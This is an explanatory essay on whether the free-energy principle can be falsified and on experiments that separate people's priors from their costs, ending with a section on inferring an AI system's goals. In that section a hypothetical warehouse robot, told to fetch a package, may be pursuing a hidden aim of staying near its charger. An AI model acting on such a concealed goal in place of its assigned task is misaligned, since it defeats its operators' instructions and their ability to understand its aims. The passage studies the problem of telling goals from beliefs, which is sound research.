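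The example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka proposed in 1910 for chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations for fish in the Adriatic, where predators had multiplied and their prey had declined while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. At the balance point, the number of predators is proportional to the growth rate of the prey minus the rate of fishing, and the number of prey is proportional to the death rate of the predators plus the rate of fishing. With a growth rate of 1, a death rate of 0.5 and a fishing rate of 0.2, an end to fishing raises the predators by 25 percent and lowers the prey by 29 percent. If fish-market records had shown the opposite, as they could have, Volterra's construal of the equations as a model of fish would have been wrong, but chemists could still have used the equations.

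Andrews concludes, much as Friston does, that it is a category error to demand that the free-energy principle be falsifiable. But Andrews's version is less helpful to free-energy theorists, because it treats the principle as a modeling language, so every claim about brains has to come from the models that people write in it.

Colombo and Wright can be right, and so can Andrews, if we distinguish a theorem from its application. "Any system with properties P can be described as minimizing free energy" is a mathematical claim, so no experiment can refute it, though its proof could contain a mistake. Whether brains have properties P is a question for experiment. Critics have challenged both the mathematics and its application. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) identifies technical problems in the original formulation, as well as differences between it and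 later formulations that their proponents had not acknowledged.

Many versions of the free-energy principle assume that organisms are *ergodic*, which roughly means that over a long enough time, the share of time an organism spends in each region of its possible states equals that region's probability. Colombo and Wright report that organicists, who think biologists should explain life by reference to whole organisms and their history, object to this assumption. The biologist Stuart Kauffman points out that nature will never make all of the 10²⁶⁰ or so possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long, so life can't be sampling its possibilities in proportion to fixed probabilities. Free-energy theorists reply that a living thing keeps returning to a limited set of states, and that they don't need to assume more than this.

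*Response to Karl Friston* defends the principle as an idealization, like Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one slope will climb to the same height on another. Friction makes real balls fall short, but the shortfall shrinks as an experimenter polishes the slopes, which is a good reason to trust the law. Beren Millidge, who has worked on active inference, has pointed out that nobody knows how well the results of the free-energy principle survive when its conditions hold only approximately. All animals age and die, so none is in a truly steady state. The principle is an idealization like Galileo's if small departures from its conditions make little difference to the results, but if they ruin the results, it applies only to systems that don't exist.

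### Whether a tautology can be useful

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that the principle is a tautology and notes that Friston and Millidge do too. Byrnes objects to it as a theory of the whole brain, and argues that a neuroscientist never has to mention free energy, because anything that follows from the principle also follows from the premises used to prove it, such as that an animal maintains its body within certain limits. Byrnes does not object to the hypothesis that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, because that could be false.

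This also lets us check claims about what the principle implies. To test the claim that it shows living things learn about their surroundings, we can look for a simple system that keeps itself stable without learning. A thermostat with a fixed setting keeps a room's temperature stable in this way.

Some tautologies are still worth knowing, and Byrnes gives Noether's theorem as an example. Under this theorem, every symmetry in the laws of physics has a matching conserved quantity. A physicist could prove from scratch that a molecule drifting alone in space keeps its angular momentum, but that would repeat much of the theorem's own proof. Byrnes has not found any claim about the brain's algorithms that the free-energy principle makes easier to explain.

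In active inference, a heater and its thermostat "predict" a constant temperature and make the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater. Suppose one is set to 19 degrees and the other to 21. If the heater runs only when both thermostats switch on, the room settles near 19 degrees. If either can start it, the room settles near 21. Anyone can work this out from the wiring. Someone who starts from the system's "prediction" has to look at the wiring anyway to find out what that prediction is. Byrnes offers this as a bet about how people reason, not as an experimental result. A principle that doesn't help with thermostats might still help with brains, but its supporters would need to give an example.

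Byrnes adds that the word "prediction" stops being useful if it covers both a thermostat and a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The supercomputer, unlike the thermostat, produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one. An account of the brain should distinguish the parts that work like the thermostat from those that work like the supercomputer.

Hohwy answers objections of this kind by arguing that a function and the mechanism that carries it out are compatible. The heart pumps blood by means of ion flows across cell membranes, and describing those flows doesn't refute the claim that it pumps. In the same way, facts about how neurons fire can't refute the claim that the brain minimizes free energy. This is correct, but it leaves out a difference between the two claims. The claim about pumping is true of hearts and false of kidneys, and a physiologist can check it by measuring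 blood flow. The free-energy principle is supposed to hold for hearts, kidneys and brains alike, so it can't explain what is special about any of them.

Colombo and Wright describe a related worry. Mechanists, who explain living things by their parts and how the parts interact, would say that if experiments confirmed predictive coding, the explanation would be predictive coding rather than the free-energy principle. Other algorithms could also minimize free energy, and bacteria have no layers of neurons to run predictive coding on.

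*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025) makes the harshest version of the charge and calls for neuroscientists to retire the principle. One of its complaints is that theorists treat every outcome as support for the principle. Gomez-Marin, in *Making life &amp; mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, similarly warns that in seeking to understand everything in principle, "we may explain nothing in practice".

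An old puzzle about dark rooms illustrates the charge. If people avoid surprise, it seems they should sit in the dark, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston replied in the 2018 interview that people minimize the surprise they expect in the future, so on entering a dark room they turn on the light to resolve their uncertainty. A woman who leaves it off because she wants to sleep also fits the theory, since we can give her a strong prior preference for darkness. People do both things for roughly these reasons, so the reply isn't evasive. But neither choice supports the theory unless somebody specified her preferences beforehand.

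### Maps and territories

Andrews warns against *reification*, which is mistaking a feature of a model for a feature of the thing modeled. The name "free energy" makes this mistake easy. In Richard Feynman's physics, it was a physical quantity, Helmholtz free energy. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers borrowed the mathematics for a statistical method, and variational free energy became a property of probability distributions. A scientist who describes a cell as minimizing variational free energy is therefore making no claim about its physical energy. Other critics say that free-energy theorists make the same mistake when they describe a system with Bayesian mathematics and then conclude that the system itself performs Bayesian inference.

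Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, answer that they distinguish the scientist's model of a system from the model that the system's internal states appear to hold of its surroundings. The scientist's model is a map of a part of the world that behaves "as if it were a map", and drawing such a map doesn't require the system to perform any calculation.

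The answer succeeds only by making the claim about inference very weak. Ramstead and colleagues count one thing as inferring another whenever its states come to track the other's statistics. They add that the relation is symmetrical, so the environment also models the organism. In this sense, the air around Ann infers Ann just as her brain infers the weather. Whether her brain represents a probability of rain is a separate question, because the air doesn't represent one.

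Ramstead and colleagues' second argument is that models built with the principle are the best possible given what a scientist knows. They infer this from a mathematical link to the *maximum entropy* method, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. In this method, the scientist picks the probability distribution that fits the known facts and otherwise assumes as little as possible.

The least biased model available to an observer can still be wrong. Suppose an observer knows only that the sky is dark on 40 percent of days and that Ann carries an umbrella on 40 percent of days. The maximum entropy distribution is the least biased model given those two facts, and it treats the umbrella and the sky as unrelated. It gives a probability of 0.24 to Ann carrying an umbrella under a clear sky and another 0.24 to her carrying none under a dark one. In fact Ann carries the umbrella exactly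 when the sky is dark, so the model gives nearly half its probability to things that never happen.

Ramstead and colleagues also assume that the systems they describe are Bayes-optimal, and suggest that the complete class theorem may justify this assumption. The theorem doesn't justify it, because it can't show that a given system follows an admissible rule.

### The comparison with least action

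The best defense of an unfalsifiable principle is Friston's comparison with Hamilton's principle, which nobody thinks physicists should give up. Hamilton's principle, also called the principle of least action, uses a quantity called the *Lagrangian*. For a ball of mass m at height h moving at speed v, the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, ½mv² − mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The *action* of a path is the Lagrangian added up over time. According to the principle, the ball takes a path whose action doesn't change, to a first approximation, if we alter the path slightly.

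Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height T seconds later. Consider paths of the form h = ct(T − t), where t is the time since the throw and a larger c means a higher throw. The action is

S = (mT³/6)(c² − gc),

which is lowest when c = g/2. The ball then reaches a height of gT²/8. With g equal to 9.8 meters per second squared, a ball in the air for two seconds should rise 4.9 meters, and one in the air for three seconds should rise about 11. Allowing paths of other shapes gives the same answer.

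If a ball rose only 4 meters in its two seconds, physicists wouldn't give up the principle. They would say the Lagrangian was wrong or they had left something out, such as air resistance. So the principle is as safe from refutation as Friston says. But the Lagrangian is a short formula, and its one unknown constant, g, is the same for every ball. A physicist who measures g with one throw can then predict every other throw, and any of those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

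Millidge invented an absurd rival to show why this matters. Under the "principle of prime action", things move so that their action is a prime number. This principle is unfalsifiable too, because we can always find a Lagrangian that makes it true. For a ball of one kilogram, the action of the two-second throw is about −32 in standard units, which is not prime. Adding a constant of about 19.5 to the Lagrangian brings the action to 7. A three-second throw has an action of about −108, so it needs a constant of about 38.3 to reach 7. Each throw needs a new Lagrangian, which we can choose only once we know how the ball moved.

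Millidge therefore grants that the free-energy principle can't be falsified and proposes judging principles by how simple their descriptions of the world are. One measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the description. Nobody can calculate this length in general, but rough comparisons are possible, as with the two principles for thrown balls.

In the free-energy principle, the generative model takes the place of the Lagrangian. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that it does "most of the heavy lifting" and that choosing its form is often far from trivial. When the predictions are wrong, they say, the application is usually at fault. Physicists say the same when a ball lands short of where they predicted. But physicists can describe balls, pendulums and planets with a few short Lagrangians, while free-energy theorists usually write a new generative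 model for each task.

A model of Ann's umbrella habit can be more complex than the habit itself. Her habit is one of four deterministic rules, so two yes-or-no answers are enough to specify it. An active inference model needs at least five numbers, one for her prior, two for the likelihood and two for her preferences among being soaked, burdened and fine. That is too much complexity for describing the habit alone, but it is justified if the same five numbers also predict what she does under a gray sky or after hearing a forecast. The free-energy principle would then resemble the principle of least action in the respect that matters here, because researchers would fit a model to some behavior and use it to predict other behavior.

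### A test on cultured neurons

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tried to test the principle with living cells. They say that people sometimes consider it irrefutable because it can describe any biological data, but that one can still ask whether it predicts how a particular system will respond.

The experimenters grew cortical cells from rat embryos in dishes with 64 electrodes on the bottom. After about ten days, the cells had formed networks that fired spontaneously and responded to electrical pulses. They then stimulated each network with patterns of 32 inputs, each either on or off. Two hidden sources, which switched on and off independently, determined the patterns. Each input in one group of 16 copied the first source with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. For the other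 16 inputs, the probabilities were reversed. Separating the two sources is like picking out two voices at a noisy party.

An ideal observer who knew these probabilities could easily tell which source was on. If only the first source is on, about 12 inputs in the first group and 4 in the second will be on. Each input, whether on or off, favors one source over the other by a factor of 3. About 24 inputs favor the correct source and 8 favor the wrong one, a difference of 16, so the odds are 3¹⁶ to 1, or about 43 million to 1, for the correct source. The cells had a harder task because they had to learn how the sources were mixed without ever being told which source was on.

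The prediction relied on the match between neural networks and Bayesian inference that Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston had worked out earlier. The experimenters recorded the cells' responses at the start of training and fitted a simple network model with sigmoid neurons to them. They derived the cost function that the neurons' activity minimizes from the equation for that activity, and interpreted it as variational free energy. They assumed that changes in the connections reduce the same function, which gave them a learning rule. They used this rule to predict how the connections would change and how the cells would respond after training.

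In simplified form, the rule changes a connection by an amount proportional to

y(x − k),

where y is the neuron's activity, x is 1 if the input is on and 0 if it is off, and k is the strength of the connection on a scale from 0 to 1. The connection stops changing, on average, when k equals the share of the time that the input is on while the neuron is active. Suppose each source is on half the time and a neuron has come to respond only to the first. Its connections should then settle at 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 for inputs in the first group and 0.625 for those in the second. If real connections simply grew whenever the input and the neuron were active together, they would keep growing past these values and the prediction would fail.

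Isomura and colleagues report that the prediction held. Groups of neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other, and the changes in the connections reduced free energy as expected. The early responses were enough to predict both the course of learning and the responses after it, which is a much stronger result than fitting a model to the whole recording afterward. However, the experimenters did not measure individual connections. They estimated "effective" connection strengths from the cells' firing.

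They also used drugs to make the networks more or less excitable. In the matching Bayesian model, this should act like changing the prior probability that a source is on. In the earlier example, a single neuron's activity matched Ann's probabilities of rain. If a drug raised that neuron's h, which sets how easily it fires, by 1, its activity would rise from 0.40 to 0.64 under a dark sky and from 0.07 to 0.16 under a clear one, as if Ann's prior had risen from 0.2 to 0.40. In the experiment, drugs that raised excitability and drugs that lowered it both disrupted the cells' ability to separate the sources, which Isomura and colleagues found consistent with a change in the prior. This result is less specific than the prediction about learning, because many theories would lead us to expect such drugs to interfere with a network's responses.

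If the predictions had failed, the experimenters would have had to give up the substantial claim that these living cultures work like a single layer of sigmoid neurons whose activity and learning reduce the same cost function. But they could have kept the free-energy principle and tried another network model with a matching generative model.

The success also supports the network model more than the Bayesian reading of it. Because the cost function and the variational free energy are the same function, a neuroscientist could have made the same predictions about learning from the cost function without using Bayesian ideas. To judge the learning rule, researchers would need to fit rival rules to the same early recordings and see which predicts the later ones best. The experiment also did not test action or preferences, because the cells could not influence which sources came on.

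Even so, the experiment counts against the claim in *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* that the principle has never led to a novel, testable prediction that theorists had not fitted to known results. The principle by itself has not, as its defenders agree, but Isomura and colleagues used it to build a model that made such a prediction. A review of research on such cultures, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the experiment the most direct evidence yet that networks of this kind perform variational Bayesian inference. The review traces this evidence through two earlier studies. One of them, *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018), compared cells' responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Isomura is the first author of all three studies, so a successful prediction from an independent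 laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

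## Experiments that separate expectations from costs

Experiments on people, unlike the one on cultured neurons, can test preferences as well as beliefs, because researchers can control both what usually happens and what earns a reward. One task is rarely enough to distinguish a person's prior from their loss, because different combinations of the two can predict the same behavior. Those combinations may predict different behavior once the experimenter changes the prior, the loss or the evidence and holds the rest fixed. Researchers can also use this strategy on AI systems.

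Suppose Cara and Dan throw beanbags at a target in dim light. Each gets a rough impression of the distance, with a normally distributed error of variance 1 (in square meters). Cara's prior for the distance is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and her loss is the square of her miss in meters. Dan's prior has the same variance but a mean of 3. He also dislikes effort, so his loss is the square of his miss plus 1 for every meter he throws.

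Cara should throw to her posterior mean, which is halfway between her impression and 2 meters. Dan's posterior mean is halfway between his impression and 3 meters, but the cost of effort makes him throw half a meter shorter than that. If the target looks 4 meters away, both throw 3 meters, and their throws also match for any other impression.

Cara and Dan stop agreeing when the experimenter makes the light brighter. If the variance of the error falls to 1/3, the prior counts for only a quarter of the estimate, so Cara throws further. Dan also throws further, but he still subtracts half a meter because of the effort.

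| Light | Cara's throw when the target looks 4 meters away | Dan's throw |
|---|---|---|
| Dim | 3 | 3 |
| Better | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Perfect | 4 | 3.5 |

Changing the light can't distinguish every combination of prior and loss. Suppose Eve has Dan's prior and doesn't mind effort, but cares less about missing distant targets, so that each extra meter of distance divides her loss by about 2.7. She makes the same throws as Cara in any light, because weighting the loss by distance has the same effect as changing the prior, whatever the evidence is. The experimenter could tell them apart by moving the targets. Once both women had learned from practice that the average distance was now 4 meters, Cara would throw 4 meters in dim light at a target that looked 4 meters away, and Eve would throw 3.5.

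### Measuring the loss in movement

An experimenter can also control the uncertainty and measure only the loss. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert did this in *The Loss Function of Sensorimotor Learning* (2004). Participants aimed a virtual pea shooter and tried to land the peas as close to a target as possible on average. The peas scattered around the point of aim, and the experimenters varied how lopsided the scatter was.

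To see why this reveals the loss, suppose that 80 percent of peas land 1 centimeter to the left of the point of aim and 20 percent land 4 centimeters to the right. The average error is zero, so a person who minimizes squared error aims straight at the target. A person who minimizes the average distance from the target aims 1 centimeter to the right, so that 80 percent of the peas hit it exactly. Other loss functions can lead to points in between.

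Körding and Wolpert found that the loss grew roughly as the square of the error for small errors but more slowly for large ones. When they fitted a single power to all the errors, the exponent was about 1.72, so doubling an error makes it about 3.3 times as bad, compared with 4 times for squared error. In the example, a person with this loss aims about 0.36 centimeters to the right.

This assumes that participants learned the true pattern of scatter. A person who minimized squared error but thought that only 13 percent of peas went far to the right would also aim about 0.36 centimeters to the right. So participants who seem not to mind large errors much may just expect too few of them. Varying the scatter helps, because one exponent has to fit all the conditions, but people might underestimate how often large errors happen in every condition. The experimenters could check by asking participants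 to predict where the next peas will land, without aiming.

*Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* separates a loss that grows with the size of the error from one that depends only on whether the movement succeeds. In a reaching task, the researchers shifted a cursor away from the participant's hand by amounts drawn from a lopsided distribution. Participants who saw the size of their errors corrected for the average shift. Those who learned only whether they had hit the target corrected for the most common shift, which earned more hits. When participants received both kinds of feedback, they kept correcting for the average shift and repeatedly missed, even though the experimenters paid them for hits. So an experimenter can't assume that participants adopt the loss function that the payments imply.

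### Transfer tests

A person can also respond optimally without having a prior or a loss function. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian pointed out in 2009 that people could learn by trial and error which response works best in each situation, as if filling in a table. With enough practice, they would respond as a Bayesian would. Maloney and Mamassian proposed a test of *Bayesian transfer*, in which the experimenter combines familiar parts in a new way. A Bayesian can work out the right response immediately, but a person relying on a table has no entry for the new combination.

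*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* gives the example of looking for a cat in a garden, using both the sound of its meow and knowledge of where it usually hides. Suppose there are two cats. One stays close to its usual spot, so its position has a variance of 1, and the other roams, with a variance of 9. Locating a cat by its meow has an error variance of 1 if the meow is clear and 4 if it is faint. The table shows the weight a Bayesian gives the sound, with the rest going to the cat's usual spot.

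| | Clear meow | Faint meow |
|---|---|---|
| Cat that stays close | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cat that roams | 0.90 | 0.69 |

An experimenter could train people on three of these combinations and test them on a faint meow from the roaming cat. A Bayesian would give the sound a weight of 0.69 from the first trial. Someone with a table might still guess well by noticing that the weight for the other cat fell by 0.30 when the meow was faint, since the same reduction here would give 0.60. The experimenter has to measure the weight precisely enough to distinguish 0.60 from 0.69, and do it before feedback lets the person learn a new entry.

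*Are we really Bayesian?* reports tests of this kind in which people guessed a hidden target's location from scattered dots. When the dots were more or less reliable than the ones they had practiced with for a given prior, participants changed the weight they gave the dots in the right direction, but by less than a Bayesian should. They did better when the new reliability fell between levels they already knew than when it fell outside them. We would expect this from people who fill the gaps in a table by guessing from nearby entries.

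But people could also fail a transfer test if they combined their beliefs correctly after learning the variances badly. In 2016, Bejjanki and colleagues gave participants a single prior to learn and twice as many trials as in an earlier study with two priors. The participants' weights approached the optimal ones as they practiced. A failed transfer test is therefore better evidence against Bayesian calculation if participants had already reached the optimal weights in the conditions they practiced.

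### Prior–cost metamers

In a transfer test, the best response changes and the experimenter sees whether people's responses change with it. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, kept the best response the same and changed the prior and cost function behind it. In color vision, *metamers* are mixtures of light that look identical although their wavelengths differ. Prior–cost metamers are different pairs of prior and cost function that make the same responses optimal, as Cara's and Dan's pairs do in dim light.

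In one of their two experiments, participants judged how long an interval lasted and then reproduced it. An experimenter can set the prior by choosing the intervals and the cost function by choosing the scoring rule. Suppose the intervals average 800 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, and the error in a participant's perception has the same standard deviation. If the score falls with the square of the error in the reproduced interval, the best response is halfway between the perceived interval and 800 milliseconds.

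To make a metamer, the experimenter could raise the average interval to 900 milliseconds and give the highest score to responses 50 milliseconds shorter than the true interval. The best response is then halfway between the perceived interval and 900 milliseconds, minus 50, which is the same as before. For a perceived interval of 860 milliseconds, the best response is 830 milliseconds under either combination of average and scoring rule.

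Suppose the experimenter switches from the first pair to the second without warning. A participant who had learned the best responses by trial and error would have no reason to change them, since they still earn the best average score. A participant with a separate prior and cost function would have to relearn both, and their responses would change temporarily if they learned one before the other.

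| What the participant has relearned | Response to an interval that seems to last 860 ms |
|---|---|
| Neither | 830 |
| Only the new intervals | 880 |
| Only the new scoring | 780 |
| Both | 830 |

The experimenter has to match the pairs to each participant's perception. For someone whose error has a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the prior counts for a fifth of the estimate. Raising the average interval by 100 milliseconds lengthens the best estimate by only 20, which doesn't offset the change in scoring. The best response falls by 30 milliseconds, so even a participant who learned by trial and error would eventually change their response.

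Sohn and Jazayeri tested the effect of such switches in the timing task and in a visuomotor rotation task. In the rotation task, participants move a cursor toward a target and have to correct for an angle the experimenter adds to the cursor's path. Researchers had long explained behavior in both tasks as Bayesian. Sohn and Jazayeri found that the effects of the switches supported this explanation in the timing task but not in the rotation task.

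The timing result is good evidence that people can hold a prior and a cost function separately, because the switch gave them no other reason to change their responses. Alternatively, participants may have noticed that something had changed and begun to experiment. That would scatter their responses in both directions, whereas relearning the prior first would make responses consistently longer. The result shows only that the prior or the cost function can change without the other, not how the brain stores them.

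The rotation result is harder to interpret. Participants may have learned the best corrections directly. But in the timing example, a person who relearned the prior and the scoring at exactly the same rate would also never deviate from 830, because the two changes would cancel. To rule this out, an experimenter could change only the prior or only the cost function and measure how quickly people adapt to each. The rotation result still shows that a good fit to a Bayesian model was not enough to establish that people were using separate priors and costs.

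### One representation in two tasks

Researchers can also change the task and test whether the same prior explains the choices in both tasks. Neil Houlsby and colleagues did this with faces in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations* (2013). In one task, participants chose the more familiar of two faces. In the other, they picked the odd one out of three. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate a prior over faces, which describes what kinds of faces that person expects to see.

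The priors differed greatly between people, but each person's estimates from the two tasks were much the same. Houlsby and colleagues could predict a person's choices in one task from the prior estimated in the other, including choices about faces the person had not seen before. If the estimates had mostly reflected habits or costs specific to judging familiarity, they should have been little use for predicting which face someone would pick as the odd one out.

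An influence shared by both tasks could still have distorted both estimates. For example, a participant might have paid more attention to smiling faces in both tasks. A third task with different demands on attention could test this further.

Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024), in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, tested a similar idea with many more concepts. They showed people images made from random visual features in a neural network and asked them what they saw. They then linked the meanings of the answers to the image features to reconstruct how people picture various concepts, including some that no participant had mentioned. The reconstructions predicted behavior with new images and in a new task. This is evidence that the representations are not specific to one task, but the method does not estimate a separate loss function.

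### Predicting when separation will fail

Before recruiting anyone, an experimenter can check whether a design will separate priors from losses. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, start with a reference observer, a simulated person with a known prior, likelihood, loss function and amount of motor noise. They then ask which other observers would produce nearly the same data in the planned experiment.

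For each kind of trial i, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence Dᵢ, which measures how much the two observers' responses differ and is zero only if the responses have the same distribution. If the experiment has N trials and a share Pᵢ of them are of kind i, the rival observer's average log likelihood falls short of the reference observer's by about

N Σᵢ Pᵢ Dᵢ.

With 1,000 trials and an average divergence of 0.001, the shortfall is 1, so the data typically favor the true observer by a factor of only about 2.7. With an average divergence of 0.01, the factor is about 22,000. If observers with very different priors all have small shortfalls, the experiment can't identify the prior, and the researchers should change the design.

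Acerbi and colleagues applied this to a timing task with short intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds and long ones of 847 to 1,200. They compared four designs and calculated the probability that each would recover the prior for short intervals more accurately than the other three.

| Design | Probability of being the most accurate |
|---|---|
| 500 trials with short intervals and 500 with long ones | 0.06 |
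| 1,000 trials with short intervals only | 0.13 |
| As in the first row, but with feedback that leads people to care mainly about near-exact answers | 0.02 |
| As in the first row, but with motor noise measured separately | 0.79 |

The basic design did poorly because noisy perception and unsteady movement both make responses vary, and an analyst can't tell from the data how much each contributes. An analyst who overestimates the noise in perception must also misjudge the width of the prior to keep the balance between the two. Measuring people's motor noise in a separate experiment largely removes the problem.

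The design that rewarded near-exact answers did worst, even though it controlled the loss more tightly, because the loss function was hard to identify from the data and getting it wrong made the estimate of the prior inaccurate. Acerbi and colleagues warned that claims about the loss functions people use in timing may need independent support.

They had better results with the slow-speed prior, which Bowers and Davis had criticized for lacking independent evidence. In simulations with two levels of contrast, the method recovered the prior fairly reliably, even when the simulated person's beliefs about noise could differ from the actual noise. It also recovered a flat prior when the simulated person had no preference for slow speeds. So experiments of this kind can reveal such a prior if people have one. But the analysis assumes that the loss depends only on the size of the error, measured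 on an internal scale that is the same for all speeds. That excludes people like Eve, for whom errors matter less at some values than at others.

*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) made it practical to study more realistic costs. Inferring someone's prior and cost function requires computing the best action for a huge number of possible pairings, which is slow unless the cost function is simple. Straub and colleagues trained a neural network to choose good actions for a wide range of priors, costs and noise levels. They trained it to minimize expected cost directly, so they didn't need to solve any examples beforehand. Training took 10 minutes, and the network then let them draw 20,000 posterior samples for a typical set of 60 trials in 10 seconds.

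They used it to study people who respond short of a target. In one simulation, the person could respond short either because they expected nearby targets or because they thought overshooting was worse than undershooting. When the researchers inferred both the prior mean and this asymmetry, the two estimates were strongly correlated, and many combinations fitted about equally well. Fixing one at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate. The prior mean was also hard to separate from the cost of effort, as with Cara and Dan.

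Their remedy was also to change the quality of the evidence. With 45 simulated trials at each of two noise levels, Straub and colleagues could estimate both the prior mean and the cost of effort with good precision, whereas 90 trials at only one of these levels gave estimates that were less certain and more strongly correlated. Wei and Hahn (2024) had proposed the same remedy in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* proves that researchers can in principle recover Bayesian models from behavior under broad conditions, without knowing the prior or how the senses encode a stimulus, but finds that they often need several noise levels to do so reliably. No such proof can cover every possible loss function, because Eve's behavior matches Cara's at any noise level.

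The choice of cost function also matters with real data. Straub and colleagues compared seven cost functions on data from people who threw beanbags, slid a simulated puck and pushed with a given force. For one participant in the force task, different cost functions led to very different estimates of the prior mean. For a participant in the puck task, they could not tell from the data which cost function was best.

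In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (2026), Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf applied the method to various published experiments. Squared error was never the best description of behavior. The best cost functions were always asymmetric, and most included a cost of effort. In most of the tasks, people's priors were close to the actual distribution of stimuli. Researchers who assume squared error may therefore mistake costs for false beliefs. If they watched Dan throw in dim light, they would conclude that he expects targets to be 2 meters away, when he expects them to be 3 meters away.

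### Whether the manipulation changed only one thing

All these methods assume that when an experimenter changes one part of a problem, the other parts stay the same or change in a known way. But dim light might also make Dan less bothered by his misses, because he can blame them on the light. Higher pay, besides changing people's loss, might make them look more carefully and so reduce the noise in their evidence. People may also try to avoid things the task doesn't penalize. The task in *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* was to finish as close as possible to a target, but participants also behaved as if they were penalized for moving away from the endpoint they had first planned.

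Researchers can check some of this by measuring the parts separately. After changing the payments, they can test whether people have become better at telling two distances apart. After changing the light, they can use the same test to measure the new noise level instead of assuming it.

Experimenters can also include more conditions than they need to estimate the unknown quantities. If we know how noisy Dan's impressions are and how much the distances vary in his prior, two levels of light are enough to work out his prior mean and the cost of effort. Suppose the target is 4 meters away, and he throws 3 meters on average in dim light and 3.25 in better light. This implies that his prior mean is 3 meters and that he throws half a meter short to save effort, so he should throw 3.5 meters in perfect light. If he throws 3.7 instead, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, he may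 mind effort less when he can see better.

This check wouldn't reveal that Eve cares less about distant targets, because she fits Cara's pairing in every light. An experimenter could instead tell her the exact distances of two targets, let her miss both by 20 centimeters, and offer to cancel the penalty for one miss. Eve's prior doesn't matter here, because she knows where the targets are. If she asks to cancel the penalty for the miss on the nearer target, she probably minds that miss more. The experimenter would still have to assume that she feels the same way about misses when she is guessing the distance.

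## Telling an AI system's goals from its beliefs

Researchers can test an AI system far more thoroughly than a person throwing beanbags. They can run the same system thousands of times, give each copy different instructions, and between trials erase whatever it learned. But a difference in beliefs can still cancel the effect of a difference in goals on behavior, as it does for Ann and Ben. An AI system may also be bad at pursuing its goals.

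Suppose a warehouse robot is told to fetch a package but keeps driving to an empty shelf. If it plans well, it may believe the package is there, or it may have another goal, such as staying near the charger behind the shelf. If it plans badly, it may know where the package is and be trying to fetch it, but take a wrong turn every time. To tell whether its goal is to stay near the charger, we have to separate its goals from both its beliefs and its competence. The complete class theorem doesn't help with competence, because it describes rules that are already optimal under some prior.

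### Goals and competence

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted AI systems to learn what people want, but their argument applies to any agent.

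Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward. Observing more behavior doesn't help, since this is true even when we know the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the fitting pairs of planner and reward function *degenerate*. The table applies them to Ann, who carries an umbrella when the sky is dark but not when it is clear.

| Planner | Reward | Ann, on this account |
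|---|---|---|
| Produces "carry if dark" whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ann does, 0 otherwise | Always does what she most wants |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ann does, 0 otherwise | Always does what she least wants |

We can also take any planner and reward that together fit the behavior and reverse the sign of both. The reversed planner flips the sign of the reward it receives and then plans as before, so the two reversals cancel. If Ann is sensible and hates getting soaked, her behavior also fits a woman who loves getting soaked and is always wrong about how to get soaked.

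Choosing the simplest pair does not rule out such accounts, however far-fetched they seem, because the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Any program that contains a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does", so it is only slightly longer than a million bits.

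An account we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the account would need to give the size of the error in each bid. The policy doesn't determine these errors, since people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even one person's view changes between occasions.

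Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable accounts are longer than degenerate ones. They prove their result about degenerate pairs, but the proof requires a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because it adds only two sign changes to the original account. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Ann wants to stay dry or get wet.

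The difference matters to an assistant trying to help Ann, because it could decide whether the assistant holds an umbrella over her or turns a hose on her. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, premises about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. No observation of behavior can supply these premises. They think people can judge one another's aims because they share such assumptions.

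### Which rewards fit a policy

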